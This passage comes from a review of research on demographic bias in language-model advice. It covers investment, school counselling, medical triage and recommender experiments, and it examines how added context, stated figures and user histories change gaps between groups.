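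Mahajan also had a second language model judge whether each pair of answers was biased. It flagged more than nine in ten pairs in both the gender-only set and the district set. Rates that high leave little room to detect a change between the sets. Mahajan also gives no comparison with pairs of answers to the same persona, which would also have differed. The word-by-word similarity between the men's and women's answers averaged 0.44, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. Interpreting that score requires the same comparison.

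The table that lists 18-year-olds in the district set also seems to bring back a large gap, since its averages imply that men started with 46% more than women. But the men's averages match those of the 25-year-old men, while the women's averages on all six financial measures match those of a group in which about 55% are 18 and the rest are 25. The 46% therefore probably comes from comparing 25-year-old men with a younger group of women, and the matched figure of 2.5% is more reliable. Mahajan's regression checks don't help with the district set. They estimate a gap in starting resources of 1,000 rupees with a standard error of more than 12 million, which suggests that the calculation failed.

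The caste result is sounder because it covers the same ages as the gender-only set, but its direction depends on the unit. When caste was named, the starting gap between men and women fell from 99,300 to 77,900 rupees. As a percentage of women's average resources, it rose from 60.1% to 69.9%, because those resources fell proportionally more than the gap did. Naming a caste did not bring men and women close together, and it added a gap between castes. After the advice, members of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, two groups that Indian law recognises as historically disadvantaged, had about 114,000 and 113,000 rupees less than otherwise similar people in the General category. Personas with no stated caste had almost the same amount as those in the General category, so the model treats Indians as relatively privileged by default.

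### Prompts that people wrote themselves

Researchers' prompts are tidier than real ones. Choukhmane and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults and kept the prompts of 952. Each person described their finances to a chatbot, then asked how much to spend and how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words and the two requests 27 words each. About two-thirds of the descriptions included a number, but only a third included a dollar amount. These prompts give more context than a single demographic label but less than a full profile, and they are probably close to what a chatbot usually receives.

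The team then simulated working lives. Each year, they gave each simulated person a prompt written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, and changed any figures to match the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer, and a smaller model converted the answer into dollar amounts for spending, bonds, diversified share funds and riskier holdings. The simulated person followed the advice, and the market moved before the next year's prompt.

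To isolate the label, the researchers used the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and put "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at the front at random. A prompt by a woman could therefore carry a man's label, and the reverse. For the share of savings in diversified equity funds, the results were:

- A female label on the same text lowered the recommended share by 0.54 percentage points.
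- A prompt by a woman instead of a man, with the same label, lowered it by 0.96 points.
- The two together lowered it by 1.50 points.

The one-third and two-thirds split is a rough estimate, because each part has a standard error of 0.15. The label's share of the total could plausibly be anything from about a fifth to a half, though its effect is clearly above zero. For riskier holdings such as individual stocks and cryptocurrency, the label made no measurable difference, and the whole gap came from what people wrote.

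The label effect is small compared with the ordinary variation in the model's answers. When the team sent the same prompt five times, the recommended equity share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, twelve times the effect of the label. An auditor repeating one prompt would need about 2,300 answers with each label for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. No user could see it in their own conversation, and it matters only because it shifts the advice in the same direction for very many people.

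Prompts by women led to about $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than prompts by men, and the average recommended equity share was 2.94 points lower. The wealth comparison used the original prompts, without added labels, and let the differences build up over decades. Choukhmane and colleagues distinguish it from the labelled experiment, which measured the effect on one year's advice at a time. The results therefore don't show that the label caused a third of the wealth loss.

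Adding "I am a woman" is also more explicit than most of the signals in a real conversation, where people reveal their gender through their jobs, their families and their way of writing. Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024), in *Implicit bias in LLMs*, ran 2,400 exchanges with GPT-4 in which only the user's profession hinted at gender. The advice was less risky when the profession suggested a woman. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result is a reason to doubt that users can avoid the effect by leaving out their gender. It also means that a fuller description may supply a gender cue along with the useful facts.

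Race labels had no detectable effect in the same experiment. Compared with "I am White", "I am Black" changed the recommended equity share by 0.03 points and "I am Asian" changed it by −0.16. The standard errors were 0.18, so the Asian label could still have an effect nearly as large as the one for gender. The researchers suggest that developers may train models more strictly against unequal treatment by race than by gender, and that names or dialect might still affect the advice.

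The label experiment used GPT-5.2. The team also ran its baseline simulation on Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, and got very similar advice. All three models recommended high equity shares that fall later in life, and their portfolios implied almost the same degree of caution. This is good evidence that GPT-5.2's general approach to investing is not unique to it, but weak evidence about gender, since two models can recommend the same average portfolio and still differ in how they treat men and women.

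They also wrote a structured prompt that listed all of the simulated person's circumstances, set out assumptions about returns and taxes, and told the model to act as a professional adviser. The advice improved in some respects. For example, recommended spending fell less after a job loss. But when they added the missing facts to people's own prompts and asked for figures directly, the main patterns stayed much the same. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the content and framing of the structured prompt rather than the extra personal facts. Similarly, a gender gap might narrow because of a fuller prompt's tone, since such prompts often sound more professional as well as being more informative.

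### Clients with a complete profile

Agliata and Hasso's *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* used the fullest client profiles, each stating the client's risk tolerance, time horizon, goal and income. The models chose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in shares. Gender had no detectable effect on the choices of GPT 5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did affect Claude Opus 4.7's choices, but in the opposite direction from the usual finding. Women's odds of getting a riskier portfolio were 1.44 times those of otherwise identical men.

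The odds ratio is easier to interpret for a specific client, such as a 45-year-old single man with moderate risk tolerance, an income of $300,000 and 30 years until retirement. According to the fitted model, Claude would recommend the portfolio with 90% in shares to him 17% of the time, and to a woman with the same profile about 23% of the time. Moving six clients in a hundred from 60% to 90% in shares raises the average share allocation by 1.8 percentage points. This gap is about the size of the one Foltyn and Olsson found, but it favours women. Agliata and Hasso chose this client because the recommendation was close to a boundary, so the difference would be smaller for most clients.

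The Claude result is also somewhat uncertain, because the separate analysis of each model counts five answers about the same client as five observations, although Claude usually gave the same answer all five times. This probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are. A pooled analysis that accounts for the repetition found no significant difference between the three models in how they responded to gender. The findings of no effect have limits too. For GPT 5.5, the experiment could reliably detect only an odds ratio of about 1.5 or more, so it could easily have missed an effect the size of Claude's.

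The three sets of results are hard to compare directly because the experiments used different models, prompts and measures. Women are 1.8 points behind when the researchers change one word, 0.54 points behind when a label is added to a self-written prompt, and level or slightly ahead when the profile is complete. One would expect this order if information shrinks the gap, but the complete profiles also went to the newest models, so later training might explain the last step. Foltyn and Olsson's finding that the gap persisted across model generations counts somewhat against that explanation. Their own comparison of sparse and richer prompts is much better evidence of the effect of information than a comparison across the three experiments.

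### A small gap and careful advice

A full profile usually contains one fact that can nearly determine the recommendation alone. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, call it "heuristic collapse" when a decision that should depend on many factors is reduced to one or two dominant ones. They chose investment advice because its legal standards require an adviser to consider the client's whole situation.

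Ross and Lo generated 1,000 artificial clients whose characteristics varied almost independently, so that age, for instance, was of little use in predicting income. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, then built each client a portfolio from the same 20 products. To see which characteristics influenced the choices, Ross and Lo trained simple statistical models to predict the portfolios from the clients' characteristics and measured how much each one contributed to the prediction.

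For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried between 57% and 88% of the predictive weight. Age and time horizon carried much less, and income almost none. The models recommended shares to aggressive clients and bonds to conservative ones. Ross and Lo summarised how concentrated the weight was by squaring each characteristic's share of it and adding the squares. The score is 1 if a single characteristic carries all the weight, and close to zero if many characteristics contribute equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for its allocation to shares, about what one characteristic with 88% of the weight would produce alone. The weight was spread more evenly for GPT-5.4.

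These weights depend partly on the choice of clients. Risk tolerance can have a larger effect in a sample that runs from very cautious to very aggressive than in a sample of moderate investors. Agliata and Hasso's results also suggest that newer models use more of the client's profile. Time horizon had a very large effect on all three of their models, and the client's goal and income had smaller but clear effects. Still, risk tolerance could determine the recommendation by itself, since the models always chose the safest portfolio in some groups of clients described as conservative.

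For clients whose case is clear, the gender gap has to be zero. Including them in an average lowers the measured gap, even if the gender label still matters for other clients.

A small gap can also come from a rule that no competent adviser would use. A model might recommend 30% in shares to anyone who says "conservative", 60% to anyone who says "moderate" and 90% to anyone who says "aggressive", and ignore everything else. A gender audit would find no gap, because men and women with the same profile would get the same advice. But the model would also recommend 60% to both a moderate 28-year-old saving for retirement and a moderate 62-year-old who needs the money in two years. A small gap is therefore evidence of equal treatment but not of careful advice. Testing for careful advice requires changing the time horizon or the income and checking whether the recommendation changes as it should.

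Letting the models search the web did not reliably fix the problem. For GPT-4o, it cut the concentration score for cash and savings by 65% but raised the score for shares, where the gender gap appears, by 16%.

Human financial advisers seem to err in the other direction. In *Unintended Discrimination in Financial Advice*, Eyting, Hett and colleagues found that they rely too much on group stereotypes and too little on the individual client's attitude to risk. When a woman states her risk tolerance, a model that follows it almost mechanically at least avoids that mistake.

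In the survey by Choukhmane and colleagues, only about 40% of people mentioned anything about risk when they asked how to invest. The rest left out the input that matters most in a full profile. If the model then makes an assumption about risk based on gender, even a slight difference in that assumption could visibly change the portfolio. This would explain why stating only the investor's gender produces a gap that a full profile mostly removes.

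Even when prompts state the investor's risk tolerance, average advice to men and women may still differ because the two groups may report different tolerances. Suppose that 40% of men and 30% of women call themselves aggressive and that everyone else says moderate. Under the crude rule above, men would hold 72% in shares on average and women 69%. This three-point gap is larger than the one Foltyn and Olsson measured, but an audit that swaps only the gender label would find no gap. Whether the gap is unfair depends on how well a one-word answer captures the risk a person is willing and able to take.

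## What happens to group gaps as a student's or patient's case is filled in by degrees?

The investment experiments mostly compare a short prompt with a longer one, so they show little about how much detail, or what kind, it takes to narrow a gap. In the school-counselling experiment, Adamczyk and colleagues gave the same six models nine versions of a student's case, from a bare label to a record of grades and attendance. The label mattered much less once the case contained figures. Most of the medical experiments that compare clear cases with unclear ones also find smaller gaps in the clear cases. But gaps do not shrink with every added sentence, and a few grow or change direction.

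### From a label to a school record

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek Chat and DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemini Flash 3.5. Each played a school counsellor with 15 years of experience and answered on the four-point scale described earlier. There were three questions for each of ten settings, such as college counselling, course placement, gifted programmes and discipline.

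At the lowest level of information, a college-counselling case is one sentence: "A {student} is being evaluated for college recommendations." The demographic label replaces the word in braces. A detailed version of the case adds "GPA 2.8, attendance 88%, no disciplinary issues", one extracurricular activity and the teachers' view that the student is average. (GPA is the grade point average, which usually runs up to 4.0 in American schools.) The nine levels are of five kinds:

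- **Label only:** one version, with nothing else about the student.
- **Background:** one version, which gives the student's time at the school and calls the student typical, but includes no grades.
- **Vague description:** two versions, one with praise such as "hardworking and engaged in class" and one with criticism such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged".
- **Figures:** three versions, with average, strong or weak grades and attendance and a matching comment from teachers.
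- **Mixed signals:** two versions, one with strong figures and criticism, the other with weak figures and praise.

The 15 labels included a control, "a student". Eight combined a race with a gender, four gave a social class from low-income to affluent, and two concerned first-generation students and immigrant families. Combining the labels with ten wordings of each case produced 40,500 prompts per model and 243,000 answers in all.

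The researchers averaged how far the labelled students differed from the control in either direction. The average was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with figures. For the social-class labels, it fell from 0.31 with the label alone to 0.08 with average grades and attendance, and for the race-and-gender labels, from 0.15 to 0.06.

The social-class result is the most convincing because the labels moved students' scores in opposite directions. In graduation planning with only a label, the gap between low-income and affluent students was 0.98 points, about a third of the scale. In college counselling, low-income students scored 0.42 below the control and affluent students 0.47 above it. If the two groups scored 0.08 points either side of the control once the prompts included average grades, the gap between them would be only 0.16.

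Imputation would explain this result, but so would a single fact, probably the GPA, determining the answer regardless of the label. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it adds the grades, attendance, disciplinary record and teachers' opinion all at once. It does make a ceiling effect less likely, because average grades leave room for scores to move up or down.

### Gaps that the average conceals

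Most labels made no detectable difference in most settings. In six of the ten settings, the answers to the three questions agreed well enough to combine, which gave 756 comparisons with the control, one for each label at each level of information in each setting. Of these, 111 (14.7%) showed a significant difference after a correction that should keep false positives to about 5% of the significant results, or about six of the 111. However, each comparison pools all six models, so a label that helps a student in one model and hurts the same student in another can appear to have no effect.

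An average of absolute differences also can't reach zero, even for an unbiased model, because chance differences don't cancel out. Adamczyk and colleagues don't compare the control with itself, which would show how much of the remaining 0.07 is due to chance. Chance probably accounts for a modest part. When they ran DeepSeek Chat five times on the label-only prompts, its scores correlated at 0.89 between runs. If the other models are as consistent and the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7, chance alone would produce an average difference of roughly 0.02.

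A more serious problem is that the measure compares each group with an unlabelled student, not with the other groups. This matters most in the cases with vague criticism, where nearly every labelled group scored above the unlabelled student. In gifted identification, African American boys scored 0.56 points above an unlabelled student with the same description, and Asian girls scored 0.52 above. The measure counts both as large biases, though the two groups differ by only 0.04 points. The models seem to have given less weight to criticism of almost any student with a demographic label, perhaps because their training discourages harsh judgements of people identified by group. Adding figures removed much of this shared effect, so the fall from 0.19 to 0.07 probably overstates how much the groups' scores converged.

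Adding neutral background did not consistently narrow group gaps. It did not shrink the advantage of Asian girls in college counselling, probably because the models still had to guess the students' grades.

Adding figures to the case reversed the effect of the label on one question, which asked whether a student's difficulties came from lack of effort or from external factors. Higher scores meant external factors. When the case contained vague praise, students from immigrant families scored 0.25 points below the control and working-class students 0.23 below, so the models attributed their difficulties more to lack of effort. With average grades and attendance, the same groups scored 0.30 and 0.29 above the control. The label had at least as much influence as before, but in the student's favour. A GPA of 2.8 largely determines which college to aim for, but it doesn't explain why the student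 isn't doing better, and "immigrant family" may suggest an explanation. These scores come from the four settings outside the 756 combinations, so that count doesn't include the reversal.

The models also differed a great deal:

- GPT-5.2 had the smallest biases. Averaged over the six combined settings, only its scores for working-class students differed significantly from the control.
- Grok 4.1 Fast separated students by class more than any other model, with the largest penalties for low-income and working-class students and the largest bonus for affluent ones.
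- DeepSeek Reasoner still scored labelled students an average of 0.29 points above the control when the case gave average figures, although the other models had moved close to zero.

DeepSeek Reasoner's result is a clear exception to the claim that figures remove bias, but it is harder to interpret. The model favoured every racial group, including white students, over the unlabelled student. Much of the 0.29 could therefore be a bonus for having any label, which would not put one group ahead of another.

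Race and gender always appeared together in this experiment, as in "African American female". A researcher could estimate the effect of race when the prompt also states gender by averaging over boys and girls, but not the effect of race as the only cue, because no prompt gave race alone. The class labels are the better test of a single attribute, and they also produce the largest gaps.

### The same symptoms, a different diagnosis

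In medicine, the missing fact is often the diagnosis. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, described a patient with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and seeing spots to three models, changing only the patient's age and gender. The models had to give a diagnosis and recommend the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Each percentage in the table is the share of 30 answers that recommended the emergency room.

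| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Gender not given, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The gaps at age 25 are much larger than those in the investment experiments. Wong attributes them to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain with no known cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men, and mainly affects women of childbearing age. Claude gave this diagnosis to all 30 25-year-old women. It also mentioned the condition for every man of that age, but 97% of those answers also listed a possible brain mass, which is a reason to go to hospital. At 65, when the condition is rare in both sexes, the gap disappeared.

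The pattern the models have learned about who gets this condition is accurate. Wong argues that it should not affect the urgency of the advice, because the condition can cause permanent vision loss and the symptoms need prompt investigation whatever the cause. That seems medically right, though Wong did not ask clinicians to judge the cases, and many of the answers that told women to make a doctor's appointment said it should be urgent.

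However, the diagnosis does not fully explain the choice. Gemini mentioned a possible mass for 87% of the 25-year-old women and sent none of them to the emergency room. Claude diagnosed 87% of the 38-year-old women with the pressure condition and sent all of them there. An experiment could test the explanation by adding a brain scan that either shows a mass or shows none. If the models were using gender to guess the cause, the scan should close the gap. Wong suggests that asking about weight and medication might reduce the gap, but did not vary the amount of clinical detail.

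### Clear and unclear medical cases

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 patient descriptions to compare clear cases with ambiguous ones. Half were unmistakable cases of anorexia, and half were open to other diagnoses. A header gave the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age group, social class, command of English and type of area. Each of ten models from five developers gave the most likely diagnosis.

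In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost 100% of the time, so the rates could barely differ between groups. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed it 23.6% of the time, and their diagnoses depended heavily on the header. They diagnosed major depression in 71% of Latine patients, 62% of Black patients and 24.8% of white patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of Asian patients and 25.4% of white patients. All ten models were more likely to diagnose depression in a Black patient than in a white one.

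The researchers kept the clear and ambiguous versions close in length and changed the symptoms, so this result doesn't prove that more detail removes bias. In one pair, the patient in the clear version counts every calorie and fears weight gain. In the ambiguous version, the patient "denies preoccupation with food or weight", has lost motivation to eat after a stressful event and has withdrawn socially, which is evidence against anorexia and for depression. The experiment therefore shows that a label has more influence when the facts support several answers, which can happen in a long case history as well as in a short one.

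White women received no diagnosis of depression in 720 answers to the ambiguous cases, whereas white men received one in about half of theirs. A difference this extreme across ten models is unusual enough that someone should check the published case descriptions for an unintended difference between the groups. The models are also fairly old and include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku.

In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of cases. They wrote 100 emergency-department cases of dizziness, each in a neutral version and in 33 versions with different sociodemographic descriptors. Twelve models answered five yes-or-no questions about each version: the type of cause, where the patient should go next, whether to order a brain scan, whether to test balance and eye movements at the bedside, and whether to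 refer the patient to mental health services. Each model answered every question ten times, giving 2,040,000 answers in total.

The largest differences were in mental health referrals for cases with an unclear diagnosis. Compared with the neutral version, the models referred Black transgender women 12.2 percentage points less often (95% interval 10.3 to 14.0), Black homeless patients 9.1 points less often (7.3 to 11.0) and homeless patients in general 7.7 points less often (5.9 to 9.5). These differences were smaller when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. Other effects were weaker. For example, the models recommended a brain scan for low-income patients 4.0 points more often than for the neutral patient.

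A lower referral rate is not necessarily worse care. Dizziness can come from the inner ear or the brain, and a doctor who sends a dizzy patient to a psychiatrist may miss the cause. The direction also differs from that in an earlier experiment by Omar and colleagues, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, in which nine models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. The same kind of label can evidently raise referrals in one set of cases and lower them in another, so a designer can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount.

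Omar and colleagues' results also suggest that adding detail may not eliminate group gaps. The researchers tested 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical information, and labels such as "Black" and "unhoused" still increased recommendations for urgent care and invasive procedures. High-income patients got more recommendations for advanced imaging. A complete emergency record often leaves the diagnosis uncertain, which may be why the labels still had an effect.

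Ambiguity doesn't always produce a gap, however. Nantakeeratipat (2026), in *Large language model bias auditing for periodontal diagnosis using an ambiguity-probe methodology*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten clear cases of gum disease and five ambiguous ones, pairing each case with 42 patient descriptions that varied in ethnicity, age, gender, social class and access to care. Some of the ambiguous cases lacked information, including one in which the X-rays were missing and nobody knew whether the patient had diabetes. No attribute had a statistically significant effect on either model's answers, in clear or ambiguous cases.

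This was a small pilot study with seven patient descriptions per ethnic group. Each model gave only 35 answers per group for the ambiguous cases, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. But the null result may also be real. If a model has learned no strong association between ethnicity and the stage of gum disease, the patient's ethnicity would have little effect on its answer even when the X-ray is missing. Depression and anorexia are different because there are well-known stereotypes, among clinicians and in popular culture, about who suffers from them.

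### Why a number may do what a description does not

*What's in a Name?* (Haim, Salinas and Nyarko, 2024), an older experiment, asked GPT-4 for advice about people whose names suggested their race and gender. The scenarios included negotiating to buy a car and predicting the outcome of an election. The experiment asked each question with little context, with a fuller description, and with a relevant number.

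The advice was systematically less favourable for names associated with racial minorities and women, and least favourable for names associated with Black women. Including a relevant number in the prompt could counteract these biases, but descriptive details had inconsistent effects.

Stating a number in the prompt can be very effective at narrowing a gap because it replaces the model's own estimates, which may differ from person to person. Suppose a model offers 80% of a bicycle's estimated value, and it estimates that one seller's bicycle is worth $100 and another's $200. The offers are $80 and $160. If the prompt states that the bicycle is worth $500, both offers become $400. But if the seller's name also affects the discount, so that the model offers one seller 75% and the other 80%, a gap of $25 remains because stating the value doesn't change the discount.

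A description works less directly because the model still has to turn it into a price. "Well maintained" narrows the range of plausible prices without fixing one, and the seller's name can still influence the choice within that range. A description can also widen the gap in dollars when the name's percentage effect stays the same. If a name lowers the estimated price by 1%, the gap is $3,000 on an estimate of $300,000, and $6,000 if a flattering description doubles that estimate. These effects might explain why descriptions did not consistently narrow the gap.

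A number probably does less to reduce group gaps when it doesn't translate directly into the answer. For example, the amount a candidate has raised doesn't settle their chance of winning an election, so a model has to decide how much the money matters, and the candidate's name can affect that decision. The school results fit this pattern. A GPA translates fairly directly into a type of college, and the gaps there were small once the prompt included one. But a GPA is little help in working out why a student is struggling, and the label still influenced answers to that question.

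Pain ratings are the extreme case, because the prompt can contain the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked four small open models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10. In a pilot, the case included the patient's own rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two of the models repeated that number every time, a third did so in 83% of answers and the fourth in 61%. Three of the four gave identical ratings across every combination of race and sex. Young and Matthews concluded that a copied number cannot show a disparity, and they dropped the patient's rating from the main experiment.

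Other prompts replaced the pain score with a description of the patient's behavior, such as pacing the room or guarding an injured leg. The models now had to judge the pain for themselves, but no group gap appeared. The largest difference from a white man was 0.10 points when race and sex were stated and 0.12 when only a name was given. Neither was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The pain score had made a gap almost impossible, but there was no sign that the models would have shown one without it.

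The result held up in a larger test, in which Young and Matthews ran 17 models, some at several settings, on the same cases and on 50 more that a clinician had written. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the clinician's cases, they could rule out a difference of more than about a quarter of a point in the pain ratings. The few differences that stood out within a single model favoured Black patients. The evidence on treatment is weaker, because the experiment with the four small models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often they recommended strong opioids.

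## Do a user's stated tastes or history remove the effect of a demographic label?

For films and music, a user's own taste is the closest equivalent of a student's grades. Stating a taste seems to weaken the effect of a demographic label, although the evidence comes from one phrase tested on one small model. A longer record of what a user had enjoyed did not remove the effect in a 2026 experiment. Three models were given 25 titles that the user had liked, but when the prompt also named the user's gender or age group, the recommendations still moved towards that group's favourites.

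A new user has no such record, which engineers call the cold-start problem. A streaming service can't learn someone's tastes until that person has watched or rated something. If the sign-up form asked only for gender, then gender is the only user information available to a language model that recommends films, and its prompt is in effect a reduced-context prompt.

### One stated taste

Andre and colleagues designed their August 2025 benchmark for this situation. They described the user by one attribute, such as gender, nationality, religion or a parent's occupation, and compared the model's 20 picks from the catalogue of 500 with its picks for a user with no stated attributes. They measured divergence as 1 minus the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of picks, averaged over five runs.

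The models were Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. For Gemma 4B, the average divergence was 0.55 for films and colleges and 0.27 for songs, so a labelled user's list typically shared about 12 of its 20 films, or 17 of its 20 songs, with the unlabelled user's list. Larger models did not reliably diverge less. On films and songs, the 4B model diverged less than both the 1B and the 12B. Andre and colleagues suggest that the 12B model gave the attribute too much weight, while the 1B model did the task poorly, so its lists changed partly for reasons unrelated to the user.

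To test whether a stated taste would help, they added "action movie fan" to the film prompts for Gemma 3 12B. Divergence fell for most attributes, with an especially clear fall for some that had started high, such as "girl". An invented example with lists of five films shows how this can happen:

- With no stated taste, the unlabelled user gets *Heat*, *Alien*, *Jaws*, *Up* and *Amélie*, and the girl gets *Up*, *Amélie*, *Frozen*, *Clueless* and *Little Women*. The lists share two films out of eight different ones, so the similarity is 0.25 and the divergence is 0.75.
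- With "action movie fan" in both prompts, the unlabelled user gets *Heat*, *Alien*, *Speed*, *Die Hard* and *Mad Max*, and the girl gets the first four of these and *Wonder Woman*. The lists share four films out of six, so the similarity is 0.67 and the divergence is 0.33.

Most of the girl's list now follows her taste, though the choice of *Wonder Woman* may still follow her gender.

This is limited evidence that tastes in general override labels. "Action movie fan" states almost exactly what a model may infer from gender, since the 4B model had given girls far fewer action films than boys. With a taste for 1970s cinema, the model could still make that inference. "Action movie fan" also narrows the choice of films. If 60 of the 500 films were action films, two random lists of 20 would share about one film when drawn from the whole catalogue and six or seven when drawn only from the action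 films. Divergence would fall from about 0.98 to 0.80 even though the lists were still random. Andre and colleagues also chose the 12B model because it had been so sensitive to attributes, which left it more room to improve than the others.

Other personal details reduce the effect of a demographic label less reliably than a stated taste does. Das and Sakib (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, began with prompts such as a request for 25 films for Ashley, a 40-year-old female chef. They then added whether she grew up rich or poor, was introverted or extroverted, and lived in the country or a city. Some gaps between groups shrank. For example, comedians' share of the biographies recommended to comedians and writers fell from 92% to 79%. But 60-year-olds' share of the jazz songs recommended to 60-year-olds and 20-year-olds rose from 60% to 80%.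 The added text described the user as enjoying many genres but named none, so the model still had to infer the user's tastes, now from more labels.

### A history of 25 titles

Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, tested demographic labels alongside real evidence of a user's tastes. Their method, PromptShift, used up to 600 users from each of two public datasets, MovieLens 1M for film ratings and Last.fm 1K for listening records. Every prompt listed 25 films or songs the user had liked and asked for 30 new ones. The first 20 formed the recommendation list. A second version added one true sentence, such as "The user's profile: gender is female." Other versions gave the user's age group, or both age group and gender. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B.

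Jaccard similarity ignores the order of a list, so Gan and Dong measured "drift", which is 1 minus a quantity called rank-biased overlap:

overlap = (1 − p)/p × Σ (X_d / d) p^d + (X_K / K) p^K

X_d is the number of titles shared by the top d places of the two lists, K is the length of the lists, and the sum runs from d = 1 to K. Gan and Dong set p to 0.9, which gives each further place slightly less weight. If the original list is A, B, C, replacing C with D produces a drift of 0.270. Replacing A with D produces 0.415, because a new title in first place lowers X_d at every d. The Jaccard similarity is 0.5 in both cases.

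Models also change their answers when the wording changes, so Gan and Dong wrote three paraphrases of the instruction that revealed nothing about identity. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the paraphrases alone produced an average drift of 0.45 to 0.61, and the identity sentence produced 0.52 to 0.64. In every combination, naming the user's group changed the lists more than rewording the request did, but only by 0.027 to 0.076, or 4% to 15%. The cold-start benchmark had no paraphrase control, so some of its divergence probably came from the wording rather than the attribute.

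To find out which way the lists moved, Gan and Dong scored each title by how much more popular it was in the user's group than among all users. On their scale, the most popular title in any group has a popularity of 1. A film with a popularity of 0.55 among women and 0.45 among all users scores +0.10 for a female user. Naming the group in the prompt moved the lists toward titles that were relatively popular in that group. The average score of the recommended titles rose in all six combinations, by 0.055 to 0.068, and Gan and Dong call this rise SliceShift. Replacing 12 of the 20 titles with titles that score 0.10 higher would raise the average by a similar amount.

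The control paraphrases reworded the instruction, but none added an irrelevant sentence, such as the month the user joined. Some of the extra drift could therefore come from adding any sentence at all. That would explain the movement towards the group's favourites less well, although Gan and Dong do not report SliceShift for the paraphrases.

Every prompt contained the 25 titles, so the experiment also can't show how much the history reduced the label's effect. It may have removed most of the effect or hardly any of it. Measuring the reduction would require repeating the experiment with the same users, models and labels but without the history.

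Gan and Dong also tried to correct the lists afterwards. Their program keeps the model's first five titles in place and re-sorts the other 25 by combining the model's ranking with a penalty for titles that are popular in the user's group. The penalty is larger for users whose history contains fewer of the group's favourites. This reduced the average SliceShift by 62%, from 0.061 to 0.023. The proportion of lists containing at least one title the user later liked rose from 84.2% to 88.5%, but a score for how well the list ranked all such titles fell slightly, from 0.496 to 0.487. Overall drift fell only from 0.583 to 0.542. A designer who controls the prompt can more simply leave out the identity sentence. Re-sorting is more useful when the label is hard to separate from the rest of a user's profile.

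Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, point out that a poor recommender can show little effect from a demographic label because its lists barely depend on anything in the prompt. They trained Llama 3 8B on MovieLens data, gave it ten films from each user's history, and measured how often its ten recommendations included a film the user went on to like. Their best-performing way of writing film titles raised that rate from 10.7% to 12.5%. Giving men and women equal weight in the training data made the recommendations less accurate and improved none of their gender measures. Balancing by age narrowed some gaps with little loss of accuracy.

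### Unequal outcomes without a label effect

A recommender that ignores demographic labels can still favour one group if that group produces more of the kind of content it tends to select. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 people who had reported their age, gender, race, politics and five other characteristics in a survey. GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly chose 10 posts from sets of 100. The experiment measured whose posts the models promoted. There was no individual reader to personalise for, so the demographics describe only the people who wrote the posts.

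Even when the models saw only the text of the posts, they favoured some groups. The share of authors aged 65 or over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rest, and the share aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower. All three models under-represented Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. The age difference is probably because the models tended to choose posts about news and social issues, which made up 48.7% of what the oldest authors wrote and 15.3% of what 18- to 24-year-olds wrote.

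A simplified case shows how large the effect of such a preference could be. Suppose the 100 posts are split evenly between older and younger authors, and 24 of the older authors' posts and 8 of the younger authors' posts are about news. A model that picks 10 news posts at random will choose 7.5 by older authors and 2.5 by younger ones on average. Changing the age label on any post would not change which posts the model picks, so the label effect is zero even though older authors get three times as much exposure.

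Pagan and colleagues then added likes, retweets and follower counts, which generally widened the differences, and finally demographic labels from the post writers' survey answers, which changed little. For five of the six goals they gave the models, such as choosing "informative" or "engaging" posts, the labels contributed less to the inequality than either the text or the popularity figures. But the researchers never added the labels to the text without the popularity figures, so the effect may have been small partly because the models already had plenty of other information.

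Content preferences explain only part of the demographic differences. When Pagan and colleagues adjusted for topic, length, tone and other measured features, the statistically significant differences shrank by a median of 33%, and most remained significant. The models may have responded to features of the writing that the researchers did not measure.

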